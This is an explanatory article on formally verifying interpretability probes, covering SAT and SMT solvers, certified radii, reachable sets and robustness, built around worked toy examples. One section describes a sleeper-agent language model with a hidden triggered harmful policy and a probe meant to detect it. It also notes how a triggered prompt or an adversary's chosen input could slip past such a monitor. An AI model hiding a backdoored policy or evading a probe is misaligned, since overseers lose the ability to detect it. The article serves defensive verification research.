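# Formal verification and empirical testing of interpretability probes: what a verified probe claim establishes

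## What a probe is and what it means to verify one

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that reads some property from the internal numbers of a neural network, such as whether a sentence is about the past or whether a chatbot is about to give a deceptive answer. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at a given stage of its computation, and to try to catch behaviour that a model's output would hide. They usually judge a probe by running it on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. In formal verification, a verifier instead takes a mathematical description of the network and the probe, plus an exact statement of what the probe should do, and tries to prove that the statement holds for every case in a stated set. If the statement is false, a good verifier produces a counterexample.

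### Activations, readouts and probes

For each input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called the layer's *activation* and written h. In a large language model, this list can have thousands of entries, and nobody chose what they should stand for, so they mean little to a person. A *readout* is any function that turns an activation into something a person can use, such as a label or a sentence. A *probe* is a readout that a researcher has trained as a classifier on activations while keeping the network's weights fixed.

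Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the standard recipe. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs them through the network, stores the activation at one chosen layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation with as little error as possible. The simplest such classifier is the linear probe. It has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant b, and it computes a score:

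s(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe *fires*, meaning that it answers "yes", when the score reaches a threshold.

The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that a linear classifier could separate the classes increasingly well at deeper layers of a network. Readouts have since become more elaborate. LatentQA, for example, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about an activation in ordinary English. Linear probes are still used, partly because a complicated probe may learn to compute the property itself, in which case we learn little about the network from its success.

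In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt and then follows a hidden, harmful policy. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team computed the weights w by taking the average activation over prompts in which the assistant says yes to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracting the average over prompts in which it says no. The probe reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

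That is an impressive number, but it is an average over test prompts. It's perfectly compatible with there being some triggered prompt that scores as low as a harmless one and slips past the alarm. (It also leaves open whether the probe reads the concept its makers had in mind or just something that goes along with it.)

### Circuits

Verification work on interpretability also deals with *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components proposed to account for one behaviour. To test the proposal, a researcher keeps those components running, replaces the output of all the others with fixed values, and checks whether the behaviour remains.

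*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six nodes by exclusive or (XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). Most of the nodes cancel each other out, and the network returns x₂. One node computes x₂, so that node alone is a circuit that agrees with the full network on all four inputs. A pair of other nodes, one computing x₁ and the other x₁ XOR x₂, also agrees with the full network on all four inputs.

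Claims about circuits and probes have much the same form, "for every input in some set, this simple description gives the right answer." The same tools can check both, so evidence about circuits is also relevant to probes.

### A probe small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them a bit (0 for off, 1 for on). Its activation has three entries:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, h₃ = x₁ AND x₂

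The third entry is 1 only when both inputs are on. A linear probe with weights (1, 1, −1) and b = 0 fires when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ 1. There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The probe fires in every row except the first, so it computes "at least one input is on". The sum h₁ + h₂ counts the last row twice, so the probe subtracts h₃ to remove the extra count.

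This is a small *verified claim*. Its *domain*, the exact set of cases it covers, is the four pairs of bits. The property is that the probe fires exactly when at least one input is on. A *counterexample* would be a pair in the domain for which the property fails, and the table contains none. Running all four cases proves the claim, so no solver is needed.

This kind of enumeration also works for real, though tiny, language models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a model of roughly 8,000 parameters on two tasks, one of which was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches an opening one. Each task had 128 possible inputs, and Somani notes that brute force was enough to check that a circuit agreed with a short reference program on all of them. He needed a solver to check that the circuit's decision would stay the same under any small change to its internal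 numbers, because those changes form a continuous range and can't be enumerated.

### Attack, proof and sampling

Once someone has chosen a domain D and a property P, they can ask three different questions about the probe, which are easy to confuse.

- **Does a failure exist?** In symbols, is there an x in D for which P(x) is false? An *attack* is a search for such an x, usually one that follows the network's gradients towards inputs that look promising.
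- **Is there no failure at all?** That is, does P(x) hold for every x in D? Only a *proof* settles this with a yes.
- **How often does the probe fail?** This asks for the probability that P(x) is false when x comes from some distribution. *Sampling* estimates it.

The attacker and the prover are both trying to establish whether a counterexample exists. A successful attack settles the question by finding one, but a failed attack leaves it open because the search may have been too weak. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about behavioural testing in general, which can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one.

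Sampling, unlike the other two, depends on a distribution over inputs. If the third weight of the toy probe is changed from −1 to −2, the first three rows of the table stay the same, but the score in the last row drops to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the probe doesn't fire when it should. If the tester draws inputs uniformly, a quarter of them expose the fault, and ten independent draws would miss it only about 5.6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). But suppose that in ordinary use both inputs are on only once in a million cases. Then a sampled error rate of one in a million accurately describes the probe, but the claim that it always works is still false. The error rate may be the more useful fact for a user who meets ordinary inputs, but someone trying to evade the probe will turn both inputs on every time.

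In practice, a probe's reported accuracy can also vary sharply between datasets, training runs or random seeds, according to *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025). And a "certificate" is not always a proof in the strict sense. *Robust Privacy* (2026) distinguishes deterministic certificates, which rest on guaranteed bounds on the network's behaviour, from those of randomised smoothing, a sampling method whose guarantee holds up to a failure probability the user sets in advance.

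### What the solver returns

The classic tool for proofs over bits is the *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, meaning a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. The formula "(a or b) and not a" is satisfied when a is false and b is true, but adding "and not b" leaves it with no satisfying assignment. Computer scientists know of no algorithm that is fast on every such formula, and most doubt that one exists. Even so, solvers are often fast in practice. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved their practical performance by orders of magnitude.

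But the activations of most networks are real numbers, which pure Boolean logic cannot represent directly. An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* extends a SAT solver with rules for other subjects, such as real arithmetic. It can determine, for example, that no real numbers x and y satisfy all of x > 2, y > 0 and x + y < 1.

To verify a probe, the user gives the solver a description of a failure. For the toy probe, the formula describes a pair of bits on which the probe and the phrase "at least one input is on" disagree. This makes the vocabulary run backwards from what a newcomer would expect:

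- "Unsatisfiable" is the good news. No failure exists in the domain, so the claim is proved.
- "Satisfiable" means that a failure exists, and the satisfying assignment is the counterexample.
- "Unknown", or a timeout, means that the solver has established neither.

The main competition in the field follows the same convention (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each specification defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

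Proving one claim often takes several queries. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that looks for rules of the form "whenever these neurons behave like this, the network outputs label c". The tool runs one solver query for each other label, to check whether any input fits the rule but gives that label a higher score than c. The rule is fully proved only if every query comes back unsatisfiable, so a single counterexample or timeout prevents a full proof.

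An "unknown" result leaves open whether a claim is true, as one of Somani's experiments shows. He retrained his small model and checked again whether its decisions would stay the same under small changes to the internal numbers. For both tasks the result was unknown, even for changes as small as 0.001. The cause was the model's normalisation step, which follows different formulas in different regions. For 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, a small change could cross from one region into another, and his method of proof did not cover that. He found no input on which the decision changed. When he trained a version without the normalisation step, the proof succeeded at 0.001 and at every larger size he tried, up to 0.01.

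The two definite answers also differ in how much trust they require. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because it comes with no input to run. Some solvers can therefore write out their reasoning as a proof that a separate program can validate. *SMT Solver Outputs*, from the documentation of the widely used solver cvc5, describes such a proof as a certificate of the result.

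### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains that many tools are sound but not complete because exact methods quickly become too slow for networks of realistic size. These tools compute guaranteed bounds instead. For example, to show that small changes to an image of a 7 can't make the network classify it as a 1, such a tool computes a lower bound on the score for "7" and an upper bound on the score for "1". If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no permitted change can make "1" score higher than "7". Otherwise, the property may still hold but the bounds may be too loose to prove it, so the tool has to return "unknown".

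This can happen with the toy probe, whose score is never below 0, as the table shows. A crude bounding method might record only that h₁, h₂ and h₃ each lie between 0 and 1, losing the connection between them, and so give a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 on the score. The bound is correct, in that the true score never falls below it, but it's too weak to prove the claim. A score of −1 would need h₃ to be on while h₁ and h₂ are off, and no input produces that activation.

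Of the two properties, soundness is the essential one for a proof. The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Even when a method is sound in theory, its implementation can have bugs. The report on the previous year's contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), describes a benchmark designed to catch them. Its proposer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas and turned each into a small neural network, so the correct answers were known beforehand. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that exact methods rely on sophisticated solvers, some of which may contain shortcuts that break soundness.

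With two input bits, a formal proof is unnecessary, because testing all four cases establishes the same thing. With a hundred input bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. A solver can sometimes still settle such a claim, because it can rule out many cases at once. But its answer applies only to the domain, the property and the description of the network it was given, and a person who relies on a probe usually cares about something less precisely defined. This raises the question of when a proof gives stronger assurance than testing, and what it gives assurance of.

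## What the guarantee ranges over

Every verified claim about a probe has the same form:

for all z in D, P(z)

As before, D is the domain and P is the property, but z may be either an input to the network or an activation. If z is an input, the verifier has to analyze both the probe and the network that turns the input into an activation. If z is an activation, the verifier can analyze the probe alone. That is far easier, but D may then contain vectors that the network never computes.

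Proofs of the same property of the same probe can give very different assurance, depending on D, the set of inputs they cover. A proof that the probe fires on everything in D is worth little if D contains one recorded activation. It would be worth a great deal if D contained every prompt on which a chatbot is about to deceive its user, but nobody knows how to specify that set.

### Kinds of domain

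Five kinds of domain matter most for probes, including balls and reachable sets. A *ball* is the set of all points within a distance ε of a centre. The *reachable set* of an input region is the set of activations that inputs in that region produce.

| Domain D | Does a proof cover every input? | Can the network produce every counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| All activation vectors | Yes | No |
| A ball around one recorded activation | No | No |
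| The activations reachable from an input region | Only the inputs in that region | Yes |
| A finite list of prompts | Only the prompts on the list | Yes |
| The whole input space | Yes | Yes |

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) accepts about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, so researchers usually settle for a weaker guarantee than the one in the last row.

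*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) compares what earlier interpretability certificates cover. Hadad and colleagues' circuit proofs cover a continuous range of replacement values inside the network, but only at finitely many inputs. Somani's robustness claims cover changes to the numbers at the model's last stage. The BlockCert method covers a finite set of prompts. Uddin and colleagues prove that an edit to a small network removes one skill and preserves another across a continuous region of inputs.

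Researchers also use the word "radius" for quite different distances. In *CluCERT* (2025), a certified radius is a number of changed tokens in a sentence. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), it is a number of edits to the dataset used to discover a circuit, and it goes up to 59 for circuits in the language model GPT-2 Small. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) gives each input coordinate its own interval, aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ, instead of using a single radius. None of these numbers is comparable with a distance between activations.

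A property proved on one domain also holds on every part of it, and a counterexample in that domain also refutes the property on any larger domain containing it. Uddin and colleagues note that a property that holds on each of several regions also holds on their union. Somani's claim about small internal changes covers a union of this kind, with one small region for each of his 128 inputs.

### The exact certificate of a linear probe

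Suppose a researcher has recorded an activation h on which a linear probe fires, and wants to know how far h can move before the probe stops firing. Call the change δ. Since the probe is linear,

s(h + δ) = w·(h + δ) + b = s(h) + w·δ

The term s(h) doesn't depend on δ, so the worst change is the one that makes w·δ as negative as possible while staying within distance ε. The *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has length 1. Stretching δ to length ε multiplies this value by ε, and reversing its direction makes it negative. So

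smallest score within distance ε = s(h) − ε‖w‖∗

The probe fires everywhere in the ball exactly when this number is at least the threshold t. Solving for ε gives the *certified radius*, the largest distance within which the decision provably stays the same:

certified radius = (s(h) − t) / ‖w‖∗

The dual norm ‖w‖∗ depends on how we measure distance. For Euclidean distance, ‖w‖∗ is the ordinary length of w. For maximum-coordinate distance, which is the largest change in any single entry, ‖w‖∗ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because every entry can move by ε at once, each in the direction that lowers the score.

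With w = (3, −4), b = −0.5 and h = (1, 0), the score is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 0.

- In Euclidean distance, ‖w‖∗ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the certified radius is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The worst change of that length is (−0.3, 0.4), which moves the activation to (0.7, 0.4) and the score to 2.1 − 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.
- In maximum-coordinate distance, ‖w‖∗ = 3 + 4 = 7, so the certified radius is 2.5/7, or about 0.357. The worst change moves the activation to about (0.643, 0.357), where the score is again 0.

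The probe still fires at a score of exactly 0, but any further step in the same direction stops it. The formula therefore gives the largest ball that any method could certify.

A radius of 0.5 is large if typical activations are 0.1 apart and negligible if they are 100 apart. The choice of distance measure also matters more as activations have more coordinates. For a probe with 4,096 weights of equal size, the maximum-coordinate radius is 64 times smaller than the Euclidean one (the square root of 4,096), because tiny changes to thousands of coordinates can all push the score in the same direction.

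### Bit flips need only a sort

When activations consist of bits, the natural question is whether flipping at most k of them can change the probe's answer. For a linear probe, answering this doesn't require a SAT solver, even though there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose exactly ten bits from 1,000. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that needs only a ranking of the weights.

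Suppose the probe fires. Switching off a bit subtracts its weight from the score, and switching one on adds its weight, so a flip lowers the score when it removes a positive weight or adds a negative one. Each flip changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever happens to the other bits. The worst attack therefore flips the k bits that lower the score most, leaving out any whose flip would raise it. If the probe still fires after this attack, it still fires after any other choice of up to k flips.

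For example, let the weights be (5, 3, −2, 1, −4), with b = 0, a threshold of 1 and the activation (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The score is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Flipping one bit lowers the score by 5, 3, 2, 1 or 4, depending on the bit, so the score stays at 4 or above and the probe still fires. Flipping both the first and last bits lowers the score to 0, and the probe stops firing.

This works because the bits don't interact. In a network of ReLU units (which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0), the effect of one flip can depend on the others, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the same question becomes NP-complete, as hard in general as Boolean satisfiability. They also show that, even for a linear classifier, if some bits are fixed and the rest are free, counting exactly how many completions make it fire is #P-complete. That is generally thought to be harder still, although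 a good approximation is quick to compute. So for a linear probe it can be easy to find out whether any failures exist but hard to count them exactly.

A solver is therefore unnecessary for a linear probe whose input activation can be any point in a ball or any string of bits. It is worth using when the probe is nonlinear or when the network constrains which activations can occur.

### Reachable sets and spurious counterexamples

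The toy probe shows what such a constraint does. Its activation is (x₁, x₂, x₁ AND x₂), and it fires when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ 1. Let the property be "if x₁ is on, the probe fires". Since h₁ is just a copy of x₁, only the bit triples that begin with 1 can violate it:

| Triple (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Score | Fires? | Input that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes | x₁ on, x₂ off |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | no | none |
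| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | yes | none |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | yes | both on |

If D is the set of all bit triples, the claim is false, and a solver will return (1, 0, 1) as a counterexample. This counterexample is *spurious* because it violates the formula but no input to the network produces it, since the third entry is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The claim is true if D is the reachable set, which contains only the triples that some input produces.

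We can avoid the false alarm without describing the reachable set exactly. Whenever x₁ AND x₂ is on, x₂ is on, so h₃ is never greater than h₂. If we add only the condition h₃ ≤ h₂ to the query, the score with h₁ = 1 is 1 + h₂ − h₃, which is at least 1, so the claim is proved. The domain still contains the unreachable triple (1, 1, 0), but a proof over a superset of the reachable set covers every reachable activation. If the verifier finds a counterexample in the superset, it may be unreachable, so we have to check whether any input produces it.

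Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this reasoning to a network developed by Audi that chose a car's next waypoint from camera images. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, so they trained a probe, a classifier that recognises the bend from a late layer of the network, and used it to help define the domain. They then asked whether any values at that layer could make the probe detect a right-hand bend while the network steered far to the left. If no such values exist, no image can produce that combination.

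Their difficulty was choosing how large a superset to use. Allowing every possible value is safe but far too generous. Starting from every possible image is also too generous, and Cheng and colleagues report that it always led to counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. So they used the range of values that the training images had produced. If a neuron's recorded values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, say, they assumed that it would stay in that interval. Separate intervals for each neuron often remained too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. (The condition h₃ ≤ h₂ in the toy example is a limit on just such a difference.)

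With these ranges they could prove that the network wouldn't steer far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it wouldn't go straight. The proof assumes that every neuron stays within its recorded range. A new image might push a neuron outside that range, and then the set would no longer contain everything the network produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a monitor that checks the values while the car is running and raises a warning when the assumption fails.

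Supersets can also be too loose for transformers. To prove a claim for all token sequences at once, Uddin and colleagues let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single token. This made the problem much easier for the solver, and the proof still covered every real sequence because a single token is a special case of a mixture. On a very small transformer, the method worked for sequences of four and six tokens, but the result was inconclusive at eight.

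Describing the domain more exactly can make a claim harder to verify. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study claims of the form "for every z, if π(z) = 1 then P(z)", where π is a second classifier that decides whether z is a case of interest. They give the example of a decision tree that distinguishes pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1. Finding a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer takes polynomial time if any image is allowed, but it becomes NP-hard if the guarantee has to hold only for images that really show a 0 or a 1, because those images are hard to describe. Similarly, a claim about a linear probe over a ball has a one-line certificate, but restricting the claim to reachable activations means the verifier has to include all the layers below the probe.

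### Why a small ball is not enough

A ball around a recorded activation is a superset of the reachable set only if it contains every reachable activation, and a small ball usually contains hardly any of them. The superset argument therefore doesn't usually apply to small balls, even though they contain infinitely many activations, most of which no prompt will ever produce.

Uddin and colleagues measured how far replacing a single token moves the input of a small transformer, where each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. The smallest such change moved the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the radius of the ball they had certified. Their certificate therefore covered tiny disturbances of a prompt's embedding but not the replacement of a token, and they say it isn't a guarantee about edits to prompts.

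The toy probe shows that a certified ball can be a very poor guide to whether a probe is right on reachable activations. The faulty version with a third weight of −2 has a score of 1 at the activation (1, 0, 0). If its threshold is lowered to 0.5, its certified Euclidean radius there is 0.5/√6, or about 0.2. The certificate is correct, but the probe fails on (1, 1, 1), which is reachable and lies well outside the ball. With its original weights and threshold, the toy probe is right on every input, yet its certified radius at (1, 0, 0) is zero because its score there equals the threshold.

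In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) explain why reachable activations are so sparse in a language model. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and they can produce only countably many activations in a continuous space. Everything else in that space is what the paper calls a "hole". Mishra and colleagues prove that *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, yields with probability 1 an activation that no prompt produces. This holds for random vectors and for vectors computed as the difference between two average activations, which is how MacDiarmid's team computed the weights of their sleeper-agent probe. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights, and it doesn't cover models whose numbers have been coarsely rounded.

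This is a good reason to be suspicious of a counterexample found in a ball, but not to dismiss it. The theorem excludes an exact match, but a probe's score hardly changes between neighbouring points. If a linear probe misses its threshold by m at some unreachable activation, it also fails at every activation closer than m/‖w‖∗. So we should check whether a reachable activation lies that close. For the toy probe's spurious triple (1, 0, 1), m is 1 and the distance is 1/√3, about 0.58, while the nearest reachable activations are one unit away. This check is much harder in a large model, because nobody can list the reachable activations. If an operator steers the model in ordinary use, the shifted activations are reachable, and the domain should include them.

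### Local and global robustness

A probe is *locally robust* at a point v if its answer stays the same within distance ε of v. It is *globally robust* if this holds at every point:

- local: for all x, if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then x and v get the same answer
- global: for all v and all x, if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then x and v get the same answer

The linear probe's certificate is a local claim that the probe's answer stays the same within ε of a given point. Checking more points cannot establish the global claim that this holds at every point, because in a connected domain (one without gaps) the global claim is false for any probe that gives two different answers, however small ε is. Such a domain contains a sequence of points that starts where the probe fires and ends where it does not, with each point less than ε from the next. The answer must change between two neighboring points in the sequence, so the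 global claim fails there.

The argument also works for bits if ε allows a single flip and every bit string is in the domain, because flipping one bit at a time can turn any string into any other. It can fail in a domain with gaps, because a probe is globally robust over such a domain if every activation on which it fires is more than ε from every activation on which it doesn't.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by letting a classifier abstain. Their version of global robustness requires only that no two points within ε of each other receive different definite answers. A linear probe with its threshold at 0 meets this requirement if it answers "yes" when the score is above ε‖w‖∗/2, answers "no" when the score is below −ε‖w‖∗/2, and abstains otherwise. Switching between "yes" and "no" then takes a score change of more than ε‖w‖∗, and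 a move of length ε can't change the score by that much. With w = (3, −4) and a Euclidean ε of 0.2, the probe abstains when the score is between −0.5 and 0.5. This guarantee covers the whole space, but it would also hold for a probe that always abstained, so a user needs to know how often the probe answers.

Certifiers of this kind can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which builds on Leino and colleagues' work, reports soundness problems in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers.

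### The limits of local claims

Izza and Marques-Silva think the usual practice of checking local robustness at sampled points is misguided (*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). They train a simple classifier on three numbers labelled 0 (0, 0.3 and 0.4) and two labelled 1 (0.7 and 1). The learned boundary is at about 0.6946. If we test only the training points, the classifier appears robust to any change smaller than 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. At the boundary itself, it isn't robust to even the smallest change. They argue that every classifier of this kind has a boundary, so a tester who finds no failure has merely sampled the wrong points.

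They also looked for failures in 13 image classifiers of a simplified kind called binarised neural networks. They gave a solver two copies of each network and asked for two inputs that differed in one feature and received different labels. It found such a pair for all 13, taking less than six seconds for ten of them and 158 seconds for the slowest.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument shows that we can't infer that a network is robust from its robustness at the points we checked. They also claim that any result declaring a network robust at sampled inputs is necessarily incorrect, which seems too strong. A proof about the ball around one recorded activation remains true of that ball, whatever happens at the boundary. A change of answer also isn't always a mistake. The toy probe gives different answers for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and it should, because an input has been switched on. A probe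 that gave the same answer for both would be more robust, but it would be wrong.

The practical question is whether the boundary runs through activations that the network produces, and in the right place. A search over all inputs can't answer this, because the pair it finds may be two images that no camera would take. Izza and Marques-Silva acknowledge that explicit constraints on the inputs might change the analysis. They are more doubtful about making a solver account for an input distribution. They see no clear way to do this, and even if there were one, it would make unusual inputs unlikely without ruling them out.

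*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how robustness tools can also find which parts of an input are enough to guarantee an answer. The method starts with every coordinate fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the answer can now change within distance ε. If it can, the method fixes that coordinate again. This takes at most one query per coordinate.

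In the earlier example, the probe has w = (3, −4) and h = (1, 0). If both entries of h can change by up to 0.5, the score can fall to 2.5 − 0.5 × 7 = −1, so the probe isn't robust. If only h₁ can change, the score can't fall below 2.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1. The method lets h₁ vary, keeps h₂ fixed because letting both vary would allow a failure, and returns h₂. As long as h₂ stays at 0, no permitted change to h₁ can stop the probe from firing.

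## How a SAT solver checks a Boolean readout

A SAT solver accepts only Boolean formulas, so to check a probe, one must first encode the network, the probe and the property as a single formula. The standard format is *conjunctive normal form* (CNF). A *literal* is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or ¬x₁ ("not x₁"). A *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or", written ∨, and it holds when at least one of them is true. A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold at once.

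### From network to clauses

Logic gates are the easiest part to translate. The truth table of a gate with two inputs has four rows, and one clause is enough to exclude the wrong output in one row. So no such gate needs more than four clauses, and some need fewer. The toy network's h₃ = x₁ AND x₂ takes three:

(¬h₃ ∨ x₁), (¬h₃ ∨ x₂), (h₃ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

The first two prevent h₃ from being on while either input is off. The last one forces h₃ on when both inputs are on.

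In a *binarized neural network*, the activations are bits and nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. Each neuron adds and subtracts its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. We can remove the subtractions, because −x = (1 − x) − 1. An input with weight −1 can therefore be replaced by its negation if we also raise the threshold by 1. The toy probe's condition h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ 1 becomes

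h₁ + h₂ + (1 − h₃) ≥ 2

or, in words, "at least two of h₁, h₂ and ¬h₃ are true". A condition of the form "at least C of these literals hold" is called a *cardinality constraint*, and every binarized neuron amounts to one.

Practical networks also shift and rescale each neuron's total by learned real numbers. In 2018, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* how to remove these numbers without approximation when translating a network into a Boolean formula. In one of their examples, a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or 1. After the constants are combined, it outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 (rounded). Since x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, the condition fails only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. If we write the inputs as bits, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ is true.

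The cardinality constraint still has to become clauses. At least C of n literals hold exactly when every group of n − C + 1 of them contains a true one, so we could write one clause for each group. For "two of three" that means three clauses, but for "50 of 100" it means about 10²⁹. Narodytska and colleagues instead used a *sequential counter*, which adds a new variable r(i, j) for the statement "at least j of the first i literals are true". If lᵢ is the i-th literal, then

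r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

where ∧ means "and". Either the first i − 1 literals already contained j true ones, or they contained j − 1 and lᵢ is true as well. Each such line takes four clauses, so "50 of 100" needs at most 5,000 new variables and about 20,000 clauses.

### The toy probe as twelve clauses

We want to prove that the toy probe fires exactly when at least one input is on. Let the variable p be true when the probe fires. Since h₁ and h₂ are copies of the inputs, we can write them as x₁ and x₂.

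| What the clauses express | Clauses |
|---|---|
| h₃ is x₁ AND x₂ | (1) ¬h₃ ∨ x₁ <br> (2) ¬h₃ ∨ x₂ <br> (3) h₃ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ |
| If the probe fires, at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬h₃ are true | (4) ¬p ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂ <br> (5) ¬p ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬h₃ <br> (6) ¬p ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬h₃ |
| If at least two of them are true, the probe fires | (7) p ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ <br> (8) p ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ h₃ <br> (9) p ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ h₃ |
| The probe gives the wrong answer | (10) p ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂ <br> (11) ¬p ∨ ¬x₁ <br> (12) ¬p ∨ ¬x₂ |

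The last group of clauses negates the claim by requiring the probe to fire when both inputs are off and not to fire when either is on. An assignment that satisfies all twelve clauses would give an input on which the probe fails.

We can show by hand that there is none:

- Suppose x₁ is on. Clause 11 makes the probe silent, clause 8 then turns h₃ on, and clause 2 turns x₂ on. Now both inputs are on and the probe is silent, which violates clause 7. So x₁ must be off.
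- With x₁ off, clause 1 turns h₃ off. Suppose x₂ is on. Clause 12 makes the probe silent, which violates clause 9. So x₂ must be off too.
- With both inputs off, clause 10 requires the probe to fire and clause 4 forbids it.

The formula is unsatisfiable, so the claim is proved. The refutation did not use clauses 3, 5 or 6. Clause 3 forces h₃ on when both inputs are on, so the claim would still be true of a network in which h₃ sometimes stayed off in that case. A refutation can thus show which facts about the network a claim depends on.

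### How the solver finds the contradiction

Most modern solvers find such arguments by *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver first looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, which may force literals in other clauses. This is called *propagation*. When nothing more is forced, the solver guesses the value of a variable and propagates again. If all the literals in a clause become false, the solver has reached a conflict, and it works out which guesses caused it.

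Suppose the solver guesses that x₁ is on. Propagation leads to the conflict in clause 7, as it did by hand. The solver then works backwards through the forced steps, combining clauses by *resolution*. If "A or v" and "B or not v" both hold, "A or B" must also hold, because v can't be both true and false.

| Combine with | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| | clause 7 is violated | p ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ |
| clause 2 | it forced x₂ on | p ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬h₃ |
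| clause 8 | it forced h₃ on | p ∨ ¬x₁ |
| clause 11 | it forced p off | ¬x₁ |

The solver adds ¬x₁ to the formula as a learned clause and withdraws its guess. Next it guesses that x₂ is on, reaches the conflict in clause 9 and learns ¬x₂. The final conflict, between clauses 10 and 4, involves no guesses, so the solver has none left to withdraw and returns "unsatisfiable".

In this example, each learned clause only reverses one guess. In a large formula, a conflict that appears after hundreds of guesses may be due to only three of them. The learned clause then excludes every assignment that repeats those three, which is an eighth of all assignments. With 100 variables, one such clause excludes about 1.6 × 10²⁹ assignments. This is why a solver can sometimes settle claims about more inputs than any computer could test.

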